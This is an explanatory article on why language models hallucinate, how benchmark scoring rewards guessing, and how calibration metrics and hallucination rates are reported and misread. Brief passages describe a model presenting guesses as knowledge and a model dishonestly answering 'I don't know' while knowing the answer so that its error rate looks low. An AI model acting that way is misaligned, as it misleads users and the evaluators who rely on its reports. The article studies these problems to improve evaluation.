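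Their proof relies on the idea that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Suppose we use the model's probabilities to classify an equal mix of true and false birthday statements. If the model recognizes only the birthdays it has seen, it misclassifies the 20% of true statements that are new, or 10% of the mix. The hallucination rate is at least about twice this misclassification rate, which again gives 20%.

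Both versions assume that unseen facts follow no pattern. The 2023 version also needs an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption, an error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound becomes vacuous. The theorem does not imply that a model will invent references to publications, because most publications appear in the training text more than once. It also does not apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules.

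### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The theorem is easy to misread as a claim about confidence in answers. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites it for the claim that hallucinations are "a consequence of calibrated models", then defines a calibrated model as one whose confidence in a statement matches the probability that the statement is true.

If the theorem defined calibration by ECE, a simple program would refute it. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. If it also stated a confidence of 1 in every answer, its ECE would be 0. It is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, because real text does not consist of database answers and "I don't know".

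Hallucinations are not inevitable. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, calls their inevitability a common misconception, because models can abstain. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, goes further and says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means the match between generated and real text, so the claim is not an argument against calibrated confidence.

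A false birthday generated by a base model is not a lie by MASK's definition, because the model has no belief about the date to contradict. Kalai and Vempala mention another definition, under which a model lies if it contradicts its training data. Under that definition, their bound is also a bound on lying if the training data contains only facts.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has only a guess, but common benchmarks don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with probability q of being correct scores q points on average, which is better than abstaining for any q above 0.

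A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, the expected score of an answer is:

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above 0 only when q, the chance of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

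Accuracy alone can favor the model that makes more mistakes. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Methods that reduce hallucination can make a model look worse when it is scored on accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell.

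Guessing on a test is not dishonest, since an examiner who gives no credit for a blank expects guesses. But a model misleads a user when it presents the same guess as something it knows.

### Hallucination rates and their denominators

A "hallucination rate" can be the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, of the questions the model tried to answer, or of the questions it did not answer correctly. These rates can rank the same models differently. The table shows all three rates, in percent, for results from *MSQA*.

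| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.5 | 67.9 |
| Abstained | 38.8 | 2.6 |
| Wrong | 21.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 21.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 35.9 | 91.9 |

Claude gave fewer wrong answers overall, but Gemini was more reliable when it answered. Gemini's rate of 91.9% means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 91.9% and abstained on the rest. It does not mean that 91.9% of all its answers were false.

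An error rate that divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus abstentions can make a very accurate model look worse than a poor one, because it leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets five wrong. Its rate is 5 / 5 = 100%. Another model answers five correctly, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 50. Its rate is 45 / 95 = 47%, although it gives nine times as many wrong answers.

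Frequent abstention can distort the other two rates. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 0% on both. It can also have a low calibration error if the metric covers only attempted questions. Suppose a model states 0.90 confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 30% of the hard half. Its ECE is 0.30 if it answers everything and 0 if it declines the hard half, although its stated confidence is the same.

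Judging abstentions requires knowing which answers they replaced. On *MSQA*, Claude Opus 4.7's abstention rate was 21 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, its share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower, and its share of correct answers was 8.6 points lower. If Opus 4.6 had declined the same number of additional questions at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen by about 12.3 points and its share of wrong answers by only 8.7. If the two models know about the same amount, Opus 4.7's additional abstentions replaced wrong answers more often than correct ones, but they still replaced many correct ones.

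Abstaining can be dishonest. A model that internally represents the right answer but responds "I don't know" misstates its knowledge, yet such responses keep its hallucination rate low. To detect this, researchers need a comparison like MASK's, in which they ask the same question again without whatever gave the model a reason to withhold the answer.

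## Which reporting practices prevent these misreadings?

A calibration error is much harder to misread when a report also gives the model's accuracy, its mean confidence and how the researchers obtained both. But few reports on new models include a calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

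Later system cards measure factual errors in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error. The card counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, also lists a test on user-flagged cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as 0. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. That could mean 57% correct answers and no wrong ones, or 78% correct and 21% wrong, so Anthropic also reports the correct and wrong shares separately. None of these figures measures how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

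### A reporting standard

Each item in this list prevents a particular error.

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Source of the confidence and the full prompt | Treating stated confidence, token confidence and sampled agreement as the same quantity |
| Grading rule and treatment of unreadable responses | Mistaking a strict or faulty grader for an overconfident model |
| Accuracy and mean confidence | Crediting better self-assessment when accuracy rose or the model just stated lower numbers |
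| Reliability diagram with the number of answers per bin | Giving a bin of five answers the same weight as a bin of 500 |
| AUROC or another measure of discrimination | Assuming that a low calibration error helps users find the mistakes |
| Brier score, with the score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy | Mistaking high accuracy for good calibration |
| Formula, bins and sample size | Mistaking chance or the choice of bins for miscalibration |
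| Paired intervals for comparisons | Declaring a winner when the difference is due to chance |
| Results by subject | Missing overconfidence in one subject because underconfidence in another offsets it |

The checklist by Kim and Kang covers the prompt, the grading rule, AUROC, the formula for ECE and paired intervals. It also covers how researchers combined the token probabilities and, if the model rated a supplied answer, the source and exact wording of that answer. The list above adds mean confidence, the reliability diagram, the Brier score with its baseline, and results by subject. Kim and Kang needed these less because they compared two kinds of confidence in the same answers, so accuracy was the same for both. A report on a single model, or on several models of different accuracy, lacks this control and needs them more.

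Their experiments also suggest which items matter most. The prompt had the largest effect on the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence, and the grading rule could also have a large effect. Changing how token probabilities were combined shifted the difference by only about 0.06, and changing the ECE estimator shifted it by at most 0.027. The estimator would matter more on tests smaller than theirs, which each had roughly 700 to 1,200 answers.

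An evaluation report should state how it handled responses without a readable answer or confidence. Kim and Kang dropped any response from which they could not extract both, which removed about 10% of the responses in the worst case. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam instead records a missing confidence as 100%. If a model omits its confidence in 10% of its responses and otherwise states 50%, that rule raises its mean confidence from 50% to 55%.

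The formula matters because papers use the name "ECE" for different quantities. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson et al., 2026) gives an example with two correct answers followed by two wrong ones. One model's confidences are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and the other's are 0.9, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.01. Both have an "ECE" of 0.30, calculated without bins as the average distance between each confidence and its outcome. With ten equal-width bins, the first model's ECE is still 0.30, but the second's is 0.20. The average distance does not measure calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model that always gives 0.5 would score 0.5 rather than 0.

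A paired interval comes from resampling the questions and recalculating the difference between two methods on the same questions each time. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt reversed which kind of confidence had the higher AUROC in 13 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. Paired intervals clearly supported only eight of these reversals.

### The report for Model A

A one-line report on Model A might read "ECE 0.11, fairly well calibrated." The ECE is correct, but there is no basis for calling the model "fairly well calibrated." Someone who accepts the 60 answers at confidence 0.9 expects 6 mistakes and gets 15.

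A full report needs details that the example has not yet given. Suppose Model A stated its confidence with each answer, and half the questions were about chemistry and half about law. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals.

| Item | Result for Model A |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Stated as a number from 0 to 1 in the same reply as the answer; full prompt attached |
| Grading | Exact match with the answer key; all 100 responses readable |
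| Accuracy | 0.67 |
| Mean confidence | 0.78, so overconfidence is 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Reliability diagram | At 0.9, 45 of 60 correct (0.75); at 0.6, 22 of 40 correct (0.55) |
| AUROC | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.71) |
| Brier score | 0.226, against 0.221 for a constant 0.67 |
| Brier skill score | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) |
| ECE | 0.11, with one bin for each stated value; a calibrated model would average 0.04 |
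| Chemistry (50 answers) | Accuracy 0.80, mean confidence 0.78 |
| Law (50 answers) | Accuracy 0.54, mean confidence 0.78 |

A reader may conclude that Model A was overconfident on this test and that chance is unlikely to explain it. The problem was in law, where the model was as confident as in chemistry but right much less often. Its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones only weakly, and the interval for AUROC almost reaches 0.5.

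The negative skill score means that Model A's confidences did slightly worse on these answers than a constant 0.67 would have. The score's interval includes 0, so the reader can't conclude that the confidences would do worse than the constant on a similar test, but the result gives no evidence that they would do better. The report also doesn't show how the model would behave with a different prompt or on questions about medicine.

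### Choosing a metric by the decision

The most useful number in such a report depends on how someone will use the confidence. If the gains and losses from a decision are known, the best measure is the result at the confidence threshold they imply. For example, under the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues, an accepted answer earns 1 point if it is correct and loses t / (1 − t) points if it is wrong, so accepting an answer raises the expected score only when confidence is above t.

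With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A user who trusts Model A accepts all 100 answers and earns 67 − 33 = 34 points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A second user who trusts the model accepts the 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and ends with 45 − 15 × 9 = −90 points. Model A is useful to the first user and harmful to the second, although its ECE is 0.11 for both.

An editor who can check only 40 answers needs the answers ranked by how likely they are to be wrong, so a measure of discrimination is more relevant. Checking the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 finds 18 of Model A's 33 mistakes, while checking 40 at random would find about 13. Recalibrating the model without changing the ranking would not help this editor.

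In betting, the exact probability matters. Suppose someone bets at even odds on each of the 60 answers given with confidence 0.9, putting 90% of their money on "correct" and 10% on "wrong" each time. Their money grows by a factor of 1.8 after a correct answer and shrinks to a fifth after a wrong one, so they finish with about 10 times their starting money. If they had split it 75% and 25%, matching the actual accuracy, they would have finished with about 2,600 times their starting money. The logarithmic score, which is also the penalty used in language model pretraining, measures this kind of growth.

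The paired difference in Brier score is a good first measure for choosing between methods that assign confidence to the same answers. The score's reliability and resolution terms then show whether the better method would still score better after recalibration.

### A score for many thresholds

Developers usually don't know their users' thresholds. Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) therefore averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. It uses the same points as the example above and assumes that a user with threshold t accepts an answer when its confidence c is at least t.

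A correct answer earns 1 point from every user with a threshold up to c, so its average contribution is c. A wrong answer costs those same users t / (1 − t) points each, and its average contribution is:

−∫₀ᶜ t / (1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

This is −0.32 at a confidence of 0.6, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. For Model A:

BAS = (45 × 0.9 + 22 × 0.6 − 15 × 1.403 − 18 × 0.316) / 100 = 0.270

Rejecting every answer would give users a BAS of 0, and the maximum is 1. The table compares Model A with its alternatives and with Model B, whose confidence was 0.99 when it was right and 0.95 when it was wrong.

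| Confidences | AUROC | Brier score | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's own, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.609 | 0.226 | 0.270 |
| Constant 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.304 |
| Model A's, corrected to 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.609 | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| Model B's own, 0.99 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.298 | −0.012 |

Model B separates its answers perfectly, but users who take its numbers literally would do slightly better to ignore it.

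BAS is a proper scoring rule. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score at stated confidence c is c + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c). The slope with respect to c is 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − c), which is zero only when c = p, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being correct. Wu and colleagues prove that this also holds if some thresholds count more than others, as long as each has some weight. A hospital could therefore emphasize high thresholds without rewarding misstated confidence.

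The evaluation covered the stated confidence of 12 models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, every model had a BAS below 0. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same scores there on the usual measures, accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and ECE (68.1% and 68.8%). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

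BAS also needs a constant-confidence baseline. GPT-4o answered 91.3% of the MedQA questions correctly and had a BAS of 0.70, but a constant confidence of 0.913 would have scored the same.

On SimpleQA, Llama's recalibrated confidences were hardly more useful than the same baseline, a constant confidence equal to its accuracy of about one in five. Isotonic regression lowered Llama's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024, but the constant confidence would have scored a BAS of 0.020. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a substantial improvement, and it does remove the harm to users who trust the numbers.

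A few extreme errors can dominate BAS, because ln(1 − c) falls without limit as the confidence c approaches 1. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate AI agents, warns that one failure with near-certain confidence can outweigh the other results. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence loses 8.2 points. With this cap, a model that always states 100% needs an accuracy above 89% to score above 0. With a cap of 0.999999, it would need 93%. Papers that report BAS should state the cap, because many models often state 100%.

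The logarithmic score also penalizes confident errors heavily, but it penalizes extreme underconfidence just as much. If a model answers one question correctly and one incorrectly, its logarithmic and Brier scores are the same whether it gives both answers a confidence of 0.999 or 0.001. Its BAS is −2.45 at 0.999 but about 0 at 0.001, because users who reject both answers lose nothing. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, BAS and the logarithmic score were highly correlated because the models were overconfident much more often than underconfident, so reporting both adds little for such models.

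### Proposals for leaderboards

There is a reasonable case for agreeing on one calibration metric, because developers who can choose among many can report whichever flatters their model. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) found this risk in a related field, models that predict quantities such as prices. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, they compared calibration metrics on real and synthetic datasets and found that the metrics often disagreed about whether the same recalibration had helped.

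But a single score can leave out what a user most needs to know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first on the AA-Omniscience Index and on its accuracy component, but 15th on its non-hallucination rate, which excludes the questions a model answered correctly. A user who needs a model to abstain rather than answer wrongly would choose a different model from a user who wants the most correct answers.

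A leaderboard could choose its headline number in advance and still publish the components. The Brier skill score would be a better choice than ECE, because a model can't score well on it by giving every answer the same confidence. But the leaderboard should not call it "calibration", since it also rewards discrimination.

Researchers also disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values. But their main example depends on discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose errors are "flagged" by its confidence. If such a model reported 0.9 confidence for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

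The case for putting discrimination first is that calibration is easier to repair. For GPT-oss-120B on SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues needed only 50 labeled answers to lower the ECE from 64% to about 6%. But the repair requires labeled answers from the setting where people will use the model. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted with one prompt did not carry over to another. A company that processes thousands of similar documents can collect such answers, so it should look mainly for good discrimination. A person who reads "I'm 95% sure" in a chat can't recalibrate the model, so they depend on that number being accurate.

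Proposals differ on whether to report calibration separately or change how benchmarks score answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a methodological gap. Adding the score would be easy for multiple-choice, mathematics and coding benchmarks, which already determine whether each answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues instead propose penalizing wrong answers in the main score.

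Adding a calibration column leaves the incentive to guess in place, because the main ranking still rewards accuracy. If the column contains only ECE, a developer can also improve it just by training the model to state lower confidence on hard questions. A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive, but it tests only one confidence threshold at a time. For example, Anthropic's score of correct minus wrong answers corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so it rewards a guess with a 60% chance of being right. The test instructions also have to state the penalty, because it determines when the model should abstain.

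Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the two proposals as compatible, and a benchmark can combine them by asking for a confidence with every answer. Researchers can then use one set of responses to calculate the accuracy, the calibration error and the points that a user with any given threshold would have earned. They would still need to test some thresholds directly to learn whether the model would abstain when its confidence is below the threshold.
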